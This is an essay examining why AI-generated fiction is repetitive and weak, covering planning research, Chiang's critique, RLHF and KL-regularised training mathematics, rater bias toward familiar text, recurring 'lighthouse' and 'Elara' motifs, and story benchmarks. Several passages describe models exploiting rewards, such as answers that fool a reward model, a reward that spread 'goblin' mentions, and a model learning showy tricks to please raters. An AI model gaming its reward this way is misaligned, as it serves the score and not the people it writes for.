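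Today's assistants also seem to plan. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave a Llama assistant and its base model eight requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. For every request, the assistant's answers covered fewer topics than the base model's, and a larger share of them had the same topic. When the researchers began the assistant's reply with a topic it had not chosen, its later predictions became less certain, which suggests it had settled on a topic before it started writing. They also cite earlier work in which Claude chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it.

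These were short answers on simple topics, and the models were much less capable than the leading ones. But if assistants plan stories in the same way, a failure to plan ahead can't be the main reason their stories are alike, because an assistant might plan where its story will go and still choose a lighthouse every time.

### Choices made by someone

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) estimates that the author of a 10,000-word story makes about 10,000 choices, many of them unconscious, while a 100-word prompt supplies about 100. The program has to make the rest. Chiang thinks it can either average the choices of other writers, which gives bland prose, or imitate a particular writer, which gives derivative prose. He doesn't accept that the small choices matter less than the premise, because replacing every sentence of a good thriller with another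 of the same meaning would probably spoil it.

He also argues that language requires an intention to communicate and that ChatGPT has none, so it isn't telling anyone anything when it produces the words "I am happy to see you." In his view, a work of art can resemble earlier work and still be new, because a particular person made it out of their own life and it reaches someone else at a certain moment in theirs.

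The number of choices matters more for deciding who deserves credit for a story than for how good the story can be. A model makes a random draw for every token, well over 10,000 in a story of that length, so its stories can differ in ways the prompt never specified. A random draw has no reason behind it, and a good story needs its details to work together, but readers can judge whether they do. The claim about averaging fails for the reason given earlier, at least for a model that has learned the frequencies well.

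Chiang allows that much longer instructions would make a difference. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E, an image generator, to arrive at the 20 in an exhibition. Chiang writes that someone who wrote 100,000 words of prompts to get a 100,000-word novel could perhaps deserve to be called its author, though he doubts that companies want to sell such a laborious tool. On this point, the limit comes partly from the product and how people use it.

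His claim about intention is harder to test. In an interview with Erickson (2025), published as *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, Chiang imagines a machine that makes a deeply moving picture at every press of a button. He thinks nobody could respond with rapture to each one, because they would know another was always available. He concludes that art's value lies partly in its context. If so, a machine's story could be worth less than a person's even if no reader could tell the two apart. Context might affect what readers think of a story when they know where it came from, but it is no reason to expect the text itself to be worse.

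Henry Oliver, a literary critic, also thinks AI writes badly, but he rejects Chiang's explanation. In *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, Oliver (2024) objects that Chiang treats the technology itself as the obstacle, when it remains a mystery why models that are good at so much else make such poor progress in art. Williams and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) compared how people and models write in *The Kate Chopin experiment*. They interviewed ten writers about writing a particular story and analysed how four models produced the same one. The writers' methods were varied and sometimes illogical, and the researchers concluded that people are wrong to describe the models as if they were agents. But a difference in method doesn't explain why the models write badly, because a different method can still give good results, as when a calculator adds correctly without adding the way people do.

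### New rules and the taste to choose them

*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity makes "unfamiliar combinations" of familiar ideas. Exploratory creativity searches a space of possibilities, such as a style or genre, to find out what it contains. Transformational creativity changes the space by altering or dropping one of the rules that define it.

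A story in which a tax inspector visits a lighthouse keeper is a combination. A murder mystery in which only the keeper's logbook reveals the killer would be exploration, because it finds a new solution within the rules of the genre. A mystery with no solution, written so that readers want more books like it, would be transformation, because it changes those rules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, as exploratory and the theory of relativity as transformational.

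The argument from Boden's scheme is that a model trained on existing work learns the rules of that work and can recombine or explore within them, but cannot replace them. Researchers quoted by the University of Essex (2025), in *AI creativity may have peaked and could be getting worse*, suggest that such models may "reinforce combinatorial rather than conceptual creativity". *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) is more tentative. It suggests that Boden, writing today, would have to ask whether a model's output is a real change of concepts or "combinational mimicry at scale".

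A model at a high temperature breaks rules constantly, but even novelists rarely break one in a way that others want to follow. This makes the argument a poor explanation of the gap that researchers have measured. Most of the Reddit users whose 300-word stories varied so much more than the models' were presumably combining and exploring, which this argument says models can do, rather than inventing new genres. The argument could still be right about the very best fiction.

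A related argument is meant to explain why a model would lack the judgment to change the rules well. On this account, taste is the ability to tell which long, uncertain projects are worth pursuing, and people develop it by choosing projects themselves and living with the results. A child who is handed a science project learns only how to carry it out, but choosing her own would also teach her something about what is worth investigating. In a classic experiment, one kitten walked around a chamber while another rode through the same surroundings in a basket. The second kitten saw just as much but didn't develop normal coordination between sight and movement.

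Pretraining resembles the ride in the basket. The model predicts text that others have written, and its predictions don't affect what it sees next. According to this argument, pretraining sets a lasting limit because the network is already organized around prediction by the end of that stage. Later training can improve its abilities but can hardly give it a new point of view. The remedy would be to let a model control what it explores as early as possible.

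No experiment has tested that remedy for fiction, and the comparison with kittens and children can only suggest that it would work. The evidence from Asvin G. and Lindsey is mixed. They agree that a model in pretraining has no reason to consider the effects of its own output, and they found that later training makes assistants respond differently to their own text than to other models' text. But supervised fine-tuning and DPO were enough to produce this change, and neither requires a model to learn from its own attempts. Later training can evidently add behaviour that the base model lacked, without the model exploring for itself. It is unknown whether later training could add taste in the same way.

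### The objection from mathematics

The best evidence against the whole view comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are too hard to compute efficiently. In *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post about the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. The proof relies on a code, a systematic way of turning information into longer strings, which she called "completely new" and "bizarre". It was neither of the codes she would have expected from earlier work.

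After a mathematical result in May, a defender of this view could still have said that models only recombined known methods. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* (2026) quoted Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". By October, a specialist was saying that a model had done so. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, producing 17.4 million lines of code that a computer can check. Aaronson (2026) titled his post about it *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocking a well-known description of language models as machines that repeat what they have read.

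The new code was both improbable and effective, which should be impossible under Cropley's formula. The proof also needed many steps to fit together, so its success counts against a strong version of the argument from planning. It is less clearly a counterexample to the argument from Boden's scheme, because the code, though strange, still follows the rules of mathematics and may not change how people work in the field.

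Defenders can reply that proofs, unlike stories, can be checked. Lean, a language for writing proofs, lets a program check every step. If only one attempt in a million succeeded, three million attempts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and the program would find it. Reading three million stories of 5,000 words each to find a great one would take a person about a million hours. For the same reason, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits proofs but not stories.

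Moshkovitz's messages offer some support for this reply. She found the paper "horribly written", with irrelevant citations and claims scattered throughout, so she needed AI help to read it. Lean had checked the paper's logic, but nothing comparable had checked its prose. Her messages are weak evidence about fiction, though, because they give one reader's first-night reaction to a technical paper.

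The reply explains why mathematics came first, but accepting it means giving up much of the original claim. A checker can only accept or reject what a model proposes, so the strange code had to come from the model. If a system that began with pretraining can produce such code, prediction doesn't confine it to the familiar, and the obstacle in fiction would be the lack of a good judge. The reply also fits poorly with the argument about taste. If people acquire literary taste from partial and unreliable feedback, as in that argument, the lack of a checker can't be the main problem.

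Results in mathematics can't settle whether models can write with variety, however. A conjecture needs only one proof, so it doesn't matter if later attempts are all alike. The same model could find a brilliant construction and still write stories that resemble one another, for example by setting them all in a lighthouse.

### What would refute the view

To test this view fairly, researchers would have many people write a story for each of a few hundred prompts, under supervision so they couldn't use a model. A single pretrained model would then write the same number of stories, with any later training, sampling method or outline its developers chose. The view would be wrong if the model's stories differed from one another as much as the people's did, and if expert readers who didn't know the source judged them at least as good and as original. To guard against copying, the researchers would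 also have to search the training data for the same plots.

A defender who credited later training for such a result would be giving up the view, which says that later training can't fully correct the effects of learning by prediction. That explanation wouldn't even be available if a base model, which has had no later training, passed the same test by continuing human openings. One failure would prove little, but the view would gain support if the shortfall in variety stopped shrinking as developers added data and parameters and tried different kinds of later training.

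Passing this test wouldn't refute the claim that models can't change the rules of fiction, because most of the human stories wouldn't change them either. Refuting it would take a model whose stories started a new form that human writers adopted, and it could be years before anyone knew.

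## The view that training on human preferences narrows the fiction

Other researchers think that pretraining gives a model much of the range of human writing, and that companies then train most of it away. *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, a post on the website of the essayist Gwern Branwen, puts this view bluntly. It agrees that chatbots write badly, but blames RLHF for making them boring and complains that people mistake the result for a measure of how well language models can write. On this view, the gap will last only as long as companies keep training assistants this way.

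### What preference training aims for

In RLHF, a reward model turns people's choices between answers into scores. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A's reward is 0.4 higher, raters choose it about 60 percent of the time.

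The next step is to find the probabilities that earn the highest average reward. That goal alone would lead the model to give its best-scoring answer every time, even if the answer were nonsense that happened to fool the reward model. The usual method therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each possible answer y to a request, let p₀(y) be its probability before this training and p(y) its probability afterwards. The quantity to maximise is

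Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The number β sets how heavily that movement counts. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the whole expression into

−β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This is highest when p(y) is proportional to the quantity it is divided by, so the best solution is

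p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the results still have to add up to 1. DPO aims for the same solution.

Under this formula, even a mild majority preference can have a large effect. Suppose a model starts with 100 equally probable plots. Raters choose the lighthouse plot over any other 60 times in 100 and have no preference among the rest. Its reward is then higher than theirs by log 1.5, or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the lighthouse plot becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable as each of the others, and its share of the model's stories rises from 1 percent to 37 percent. With β at 0.05, its share rises to 97 percent.

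*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that, under common settings, including a small β, the solution training aims for is itself concentrated on a narrow range of outputs, so finding it more exactly wouldn't restore variety.

The raters' choices can't correct this, because they contain no information about variety. A rater compares two answers to one request and can't tell that a thousand other people have received stories about the same lighthouse.

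### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters' choices lean in a particular direction. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they have met before, and that they tend to judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. The researchers therefore treat the reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being probable under the starting model:

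r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p₀(y)

Here α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. (The full version has a noise term, which is the same for every answer to a request and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the solution above produces a factor of exp(α log p₀(y) / β), which is the same as p₀(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the p₀(y) already there gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

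Among equally good stories, the last factor is the same, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Any α above zero makes the power greater than 1, which raises the share of the stories that were already most probable. This has the same effect on whole stories that a low temperature has on single tokens.

Suppose a model has 91 equally good plots to choose from. The lighthouse plot has a probability of 0.10, and each of the other ninety has 0.01. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring turns 0.10 into 0.01 and each 0.01 into 0.0001, so the ninety other plots add up to 0.009. The lighthouse plot's share of the total is then 0.01 / 0.019, or about 53 percent.

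| Power | Lighthouse | Each other plot | Chance that two stories share a plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (α = 0) | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 (α = β) | 53% | 0.5% | 28% |
| 3 (α = 2β) | 92% | 0.1% | 84% |

When the probabilities are raised to the power of 3, the ninety other plots are still possible and just as good as the lighthouse plot, but together they make up only about one story in twelve.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a collection of assistant answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under a base model, then used the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how much a higher average raised the chance of a better helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model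 and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of getting the better rating was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more probable than the other answer than when it was one standard deviation less probable.

So raters tended to prefer probable text, but familiarity may not have been the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. A broader check has the same weakness, because the researchers did not match the pairs of answers for quality. Across four collections of preferences, five base models gave the higher probability to the preferred answer in 52 to 62 percent of pairs. In one collection, GPT-4 had chosen the preferred answers.

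The estimate also can't go directly into the formula, which uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The researchers measured the average per token, which is 500 times smaller for a 500-token story. With β at 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give a power of 6.7, enough to remove nearly all variety. Dividing α by 500 first gives a power of about 1.01, and a plot that was 10 times as probable as another would become only 10.3 times as probable. Raters might care much more about a familiar plot than about familiar wording, but ratings of assistant answers can't show that. The derivation explains how a preference for the familiar would narrow fiction, but it doesn't predict by how much.

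### Where the lighthouses come from

The lighthouse stories provide a test case because one of the models that write them, a small Olmo 3, has public training data. Hamilton and Mimno sampled it alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-Mini, giving each model five versions of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words. These were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven professions such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and "lighthouse", which alone appeared in 51.2 percent. Elias was the most common of the three names in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

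People rarely write such stories. Fewer than one in a thousand stories from r/WritingPrompts mentioned a lighthouse (235 of 272,600). The name Elias was about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The words were also rare in Olmo 3's pretraining text, even in the part a classifier had marked as fiction.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched Olmo 3's post-training data and found 78,958 stories, of which only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0 percent of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the data for reinforcement learning. The study did not measure how often the model itself wrote such stories after each stage. Even the highest share in the data is far below the share among the finished model's stories. "Lighthouse" appeared about 190 times as often in Olmo's stories as in the post-training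 stories, and "Elara" about 60 times as often.

The cause of the amplification is a matter of conjecture. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction or contain crude or sexual material. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave stories like the lighthouse keeper's as a safe choice, but they did not test this. Mozo Quesada and colleagues go too far in calling the study an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents, because the study found where the words occur but also found that their frequency there can't explain the result.

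A taste for the familiar could instead explain the amplification, since it would enlarge any lead that lighthouse stories already had. The counts can't confirm this either, because Hamilton and Mimno looked only at the preferred answers in the preference pairs. DPO trains a model on the difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one. If the rejected stories had just as many lighthouses, training on the pairs would do little to make the model write about lighthouses more often.

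The amplification may also be smaller than it appears from the counts. Most of the 78,958 stories came from conversations in which users could ask for anything, and a request for a story about two cartoon characters is unlikely to produce a lighthouse keeper. If only a few thousand of the stories answered a request as open as "Write a story", lighthouses could be common among those but rare overall.

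In another case, OpenAI traced a verbal habit to a particular reward (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent. Two-thirds of the mentions were in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, although that setting produced only 2.5 percent of answers. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks, it found that the reward meant to encourage this personality favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked. The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and many examples with goblins ended up in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training.

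This shows that a bias in one reward can spread across a whole product, and that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers can then strengthen it. However, the goblins did not depend on a preference for the familiar, since the reward favoured them even though they are an odd metaphor in most conversations.

### Why companies don't train for voice

If preference training can amplify almost any habit, companies could in principle use it to produce distinctive fiction. Nathan Lambert, who helps train the Olmo models, explains why they don't in *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay from his newsletter Interconnects. He argues that good writing needs a voice and that nearly every part of the process works against one.

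Developers balance style with many other goals during preference training, including helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and style is one of the hardest to measure. Users disagree about what good writing is, but developers aim for the average user, so quirks that some readers would love tend to disappear. Companies often pay raters per item, which gives raters a reason to move on from an answer that takes longer to appreciate. Companies also train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects and avoid strong opinions, but Lambert thinks the best writing states its opinions openly.

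The market doesn't reward better prose either. Lambert's example is GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better than other models but was slow and expensive, so OpenAI soon withdrew it. He doesn't believe any company would give up skill in mathematics or coding for a small improvement in writing. He would find literary prose worse than plain text for much of his own use of AI.

Lambert calls the problem a structural limitation, by which he means that it comes from training and the market. He thinks base models show that great writing is possible, though they produce it unreliably. He also thinks a company could afford to build a model just for writing by redesigning post-training from start to finish, but he doesn't expect even that model to come close to the best human writers within a few years. His essay offers an insider's judgment without measurements of its own, and it is better evidence of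 what companies try to do than of what a model built for writing would achieve.

The choices in the training data may not even be people's. Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, as described earlier, came from other models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models give higher scores to the style of certain model families, so a model can get a higher reward by writing like one of them, even if its answers are no better. In that case, the familiar text that training rewards would be text typical of other models.

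### Effects that work once

Lambert's account explains why a model's prose might be bland, but some AI fiction is overwrought. In the essay *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the blogger nostalgebraist described this fault in stories by DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025. The stories were full of what nostalgebraist called "eyeball kicks", the poet Allen Ginsberg's term for showy phrases that grab the reader's attention. Many of these phrases join something abstract to something physical. In one story, a jar of laughter breaks and the sound pools on the floor like amber.

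Scott Alexander (2026), in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, suggests how a model might learn to write this way. He supposes that R1 and an experimental OpenAI fiction model wrote in various styles, and that people with little training in judging prose rated the results. A model of limited ability under strong pressure to score well would then learn a few easy tricks. It could memorise some impressive words, such as "echo" and "whisper", and a recipe for combining them. He parodies the result with "Her lips were the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", which sounds literary only at first.

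Alexander compares this to an essay by a Kenyan writer, who recalls learning lists of "wow words" for a school exam in English composition. He argues that there, too, writers with limited English were under pressure to impress graders whose own English was limited. He describes bad taste as the overuse of effects that are easy to produce and please almost everyone at first. Each of R1's phrases might be fine alone but become grating when one appears every three sentences.

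Raters who compare two short answers would be slow to notice that kind of overuse, and they would never see the same image return across hundreds of stories. This helps explain how prose could win comparisons and still annoy regular readers. But Alexander is guessing about how the two models were trained, and he describes R1 as small by current standards. If limited ability is part of the cause, more capable models should depend less on such tricks even with the same raters.

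His explanation is also hard to reconcile with the argument about familiar text. "A jar of laughter" is an improbable phrase in ordinary prose, so a reward for probable text should make it rarer. Raters may like both conventional plots and showy sentences. Or they may have no general taste for the familiar, and preference training may exaggerate whatever they like. Either is consistent with the formula from the start of this section, in which training concentrates a model's stories on anything that earns a higher reward.

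### What sharpening leaves unexplained

The main objection to this view is that preference training can narrow a model's fiction but may not account for the whole gap. Among equally good stories, raters' preference for the familiar raises probabilities to a power, which never changes their order. It can make the most common kind of story more common, but it can't make a rare kind the most common. "Elara" appears about once per million words in the fiction part of Olmo 3's pretraining text and 108 times per million in its post-training stories. Something other than raters' taste must have caused the increase. Lighthouses are also so rare in human fiction that a reader who simply preferred familiar stories would be unlikely to choose them.

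A defender could reply that overall frequencies don't show what a base model would write after a request as open as "Write a story", and that lighthouses might already be most common in those stories. Sampling from the base model would settle this, but Hamilton and Mimno sampled only finished assistants.

Another problem for this view is that some of the narrowing happens before preference training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through post-training. Their stories became more predictable to an outside model, and almost all of that change happened at SFT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that the stage at which Olmo 3 loses the most variety depends on the training data. For its reasoning version, that stage is SFT. SFT can narrow a model's stories when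 the example answers are alike, even if nobody compares one answer with another.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether post-training makes a model prefer predictable stories when judging them. Each version of a model read 200 pairs of short stories from the other model family, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each story being better. By their best estimates, no trained version favored the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so an increase of up to about 5 points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. A model's judgments may not match the rewards that shaped its writing, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that the preference data strongly favors familiar stories. But it shows that a model's writing can become more predictable while its judgments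 barely change.

The formula describes an ideal result of one kind of training. Karouzos and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's last stage of reinforcement learning has no penalty for leaving the starting model, so there is no β to put into the equation. A language model's answers can also be too spread out, a fault that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) deals with alongside narrowing.

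Even if this view fully explained the loss of variety, it would not explain the complaints about quality. In the example with 91 plots, the lighthouse story is as good as the rest, and training changes only how often it appears. To explain weak prose, the view's proponents must also claim either that raters reward the wrong things, as Alexander suggests, or that companies don't try to reward the right ones, as Lambert suggests. Changing the preferences also wouldn't fix the errors from pretraining, in which models underestimate the probability of rare but well-formed text.

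These causes would call for different remedies. If training has only made unusual stories less probable, the model can still write them, and a different kind of prompt might produce them. Zhang and colleagues report some success when they ask for several answers and their probabilities at once. If the examples used in SFT are the main cause, developers would have to replace them. And if Lambert is right about the market, the gap could last for years after researchers learn how to close it, because no company would have enough reason to pay for the training.

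## The view that the gap is temporary or already closing

If companies have little reason to train models for fiction, as Lambert argues, then today's stories are weak evidence of what the technology could do. People who think the gap is temporary add that a bare request to a chatbot brings out its habits rather than its best work, and that laboratories have put far more effort into code and mathematics than into fiction. Confident claims about what language models could never do have often been wrong, most recently in mathematics. Some stories written with AI have already won literary prizes.

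Some evidence suggests that better procedures get better stories out of the same model. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind tool for fiction writers that runs on ordinary Gemini models but splits the work into steps. The model first lists well-known stories to avoid, then plans each scene and what each character wants from it. In the more elaborate versions, it also produces several candidates, lists the strengths and weaknesses of each, and keeps the best. This search gave significantly better stories in the team's evaluations but was much slower. The team relied partly on an automatic judge, so some of the gain may come from producing what such judges score highly.

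Training for fiction seems to help too. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compared a model trained for creative writing with two assistants, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on seven tests of storytelling. On a test of whether a mystery stays unresolved, the specialised model scored 32.2 percent and both assistants scored below 8 percent. Claude beat the specialised model on three other tests, which measured whether a story has a clear opening situation, a steady viewpoint and a goal that remains active. The paper attributes this pattern to companies training assistants to answer questions and clear up uncertainty, whereas a mystery writer has to withhold the answer. That explanation is a guess, but it fits the results.

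*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2025) found a similar pattern across 17 models. The largest models scored about 15 percent higher than smaller open ones on creative writing and logical reasoning. But they had no significant advantage on divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, such as unusual uses for a bottle. The researchers note that developers have focused much less on this skill in post-training. That could explain the result, but the skill could also be harder to improve.

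### The 2023 test

The best-known measurement of the quality gap is now three years old. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight people with writing backgrounds, including professors, MFA students and a screenwriter, how they would judge a short story. The researchers merged their 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no questions, grouped under the headings of an established psychological test of creativity.

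They then chose 12 stories from the New Yorker, by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux, and had GPT-4 reduce each to a one-sentence plot. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every plot. The models' first drafts were too short, so the researchers had the models expand them repeatedly, up to 20 times, until they were roughly as long as the originals. Ten new experts read the stories in sets of four without knowing where they came from. Three experts judged each story, giving 36 answers per question for each source. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

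| Question, in short | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | New Yorker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parts form a satisfying whole? | 33 | 56 | 92 |
| Does the handling of time feel right? | 53 | 61 | 94 |
| Are scene and summary in balance? | 50 | 58 | 92 |
| Is the use of metaphor or allusion sophisticated? | 36 | 14 | 89 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 19 | 33 | 92 |
| Are inner life and outward action in balance? | 19 | 36 | 92 |
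| Are the perspectives varied and convincing? | 17 | 19 | 72 |
| Are the turns both surprising and fitting? | 19 | 31 | 89 |
| Is the form original? | 8 | 0 | 64 |
| Is the story free of clichés? | 44 | 19 | 92 |
| Would a reader take away an original idea? | 19 | 11 | 75 |
| Is the world believable to the senses? | 42 | 58 | 94 |
| Are the characters as complex as they should be? | 17 | 17 | 61 |
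| Is there meaning beneath the surface? | 11 | 6 | 89 |
| All 14 questions | 28 | 30 | 85 |

On average, New Yorker stories passed 11.9 of the 14 questions, Claude stories 4.2 and GPT-3.5 stories 1.2. The models came closest on pace and setting and did worst on form and subtext. The experts ranked the New Yorker story first in 32 of 36 readings. They often disagreed about individual questions but agreed well on how many questions a story passed (a correlation of 0.69).

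These figures compare early chatbots with some of the most heavily selected fiction in English. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) points out that this comparison may overstate the gap, and that a one-sentence plot may have restricted what the models wrote. Repeatedly expanding the models' stories could also have padded them. Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding stories by amateurs, but found them too expensive and difficult to collect. Each question concerns a single story, so the test covers quality and originality but not variety across stories.

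Nobody appears to have repeated the full test with expert readers on later models. Hou and colleagues used some of its questions to evaluate stories by their 17 models, and *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) applied the test's criteria to several more, but both used a language model as the judge. When Chakrabarty and colleagues tried that in 2023, the models' judgments had almost no correlation with the experts'. Hou and colleagues checked their judge against people, so it is probably better, but its scores still can't be compared with the 85 percent that experts gave the New Yorker stories.

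*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the 2023 study, which had the same lead researcher and a subtitle that called the creativity of language models a "false promise". In the newer experiment, 28 writers with MFA training competed against three models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts, expert judges preferred the human version 82.7 percent of the time. In the 2023 study, the New Yorker story beat all three models in 89 percent of readings, so its rate against any one of them was at least that high. The two studies aren't really comparable, because imitating an author is a different task and the human competitors were less eminent, so the lower figure may not reflect even a small improvement in prompted models. After models were fine-tuned on an author's work, experts preferred the AI version 62 percent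 of the time.

### What the story benchmarks reward

Developers and users mostly follow progress through public leaderboards, which are updated far more often than anyone can hire experts to judge the writing. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) describes three of them. In the creative-writing section of Chatbot Arena, users submit a request and vote for the better of two answers. In EQ-Bench, models answer 32 prompts on subjects such as humour and romance, and Claude Sonnet compares the answers on nine criteria. A test by the developer Lech Mazur requires a short story to include specified elements, such as a character, an object and a motivation.

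The same paper checked how closely each ranking follows MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was 0.87 for the Arena and 0.47 for Mazur's test. Squaring these numbers shows that general ability could account for about 76 percent of the differences between models on the Arena and 22 percent on Mazur's test. So when a new model reaches the top of the Arena's writing ranking, most of its rise is predictable from its knowledge and reasoning. The model may well write better fiction, since a more capable model can keep a plot consistent, but its rise isn't separate evidence that developers have solved a problem specific to fiction.

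All three rankings also compare models with each other, so they don't show how far any model is from a good human writer, even if every model improves. Mazur's test used to give marks out of ten, but in 2026 it switched to head-to-head comparisons judged by language models. Such comparisons can still separate the best models when they would all get close to full marks on a fixed scale.

Even a perfect mark on such a test would show little about originality. Suppose the required elements are a tax inspector, a brass key, a harbour, jealousy and a hopeful tone. A model could have the inspector find the key in a lighthouse, uncover the keeper's jealousy of a dead brother and watch him forgive it at dawn. Every element serves the plot, so the story meets the brief. But the unusual combination came from whoever wrote the brief, and the model's own additions, such as the lighthouse, are more conventional.

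Different briefs could even hide a lack of variety, because ten stories with different required elements will look different even if they share the same underlying plot. SourcePulse, a site that summarises software projects, lists as a limitation of Mazur's test that it grades stories individually and may miss patterns that recur across a model's output. Gwern, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, made a broader complaint about models from 2024, arguing that benchmarks scored each answer in isolation, so they never penalised mode collapse and developers had no reason to prioritise fixing it. If he is right, it is unsurprising that variety has lagged, and rising scores on those benchmarks are no evidence that the gap in variety is closing.

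### Variety over three years

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), the only study to follow variety across generations of models, found that it fell. The researchers collected answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects and answered 100 open-ended requests from real users, only some of which called for creative writing. The researchers sorted the models by release date into nine groups. Within each group, they compared answers from different companies' models to the same prompt by measuring the distance between the answers' embeddings, where 0 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

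The average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest for the unusual uses, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the users' requests. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the trend was downward every time.

The second decline is consistent but tiny, about 4 percent over more than three years. The first is much larger, but it could partly reflect changes in format. The researchers treated each list of uses as a single text and did not control for its length, so newer models might look more alike because they write longer lists in the same style. They also collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so the study shows that different companies' models have become more alike, but not whether any single model repeats itself more or less than its predecessors did.

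An earlier study, *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025), also found no improvement in originality over the previous 18 to 24 months. It gave 14 models the unusual-uses task and another that involves naming unrelated words, and only 0.28 percent of the answers reached the level of the top tenth of people. Those models are now well behind the best, and neither task resembles writing a story. Still, models improved enormously at mathematics during the period studied, and these short tests of creativity show no sign of a similar improvement.

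### Prizes for stories written with AI

Literary prizes provide some of the most striking evidence for this view. The best numbers come from the Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a Japanese prize for fiction based on scientific ideas that accepts work made with AI. Dentsu-ho reported that, at one earlier ceremony, an organiser said AI had written seven of the entries and none had reached the final selection. Nikkei's announcement for 2026, *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏*, reported 2,107 entries and classed 491 of them as partly AI-made, up from 93 of 1,657 the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division, including the grand prize winner, had used AI somewhere in the process.

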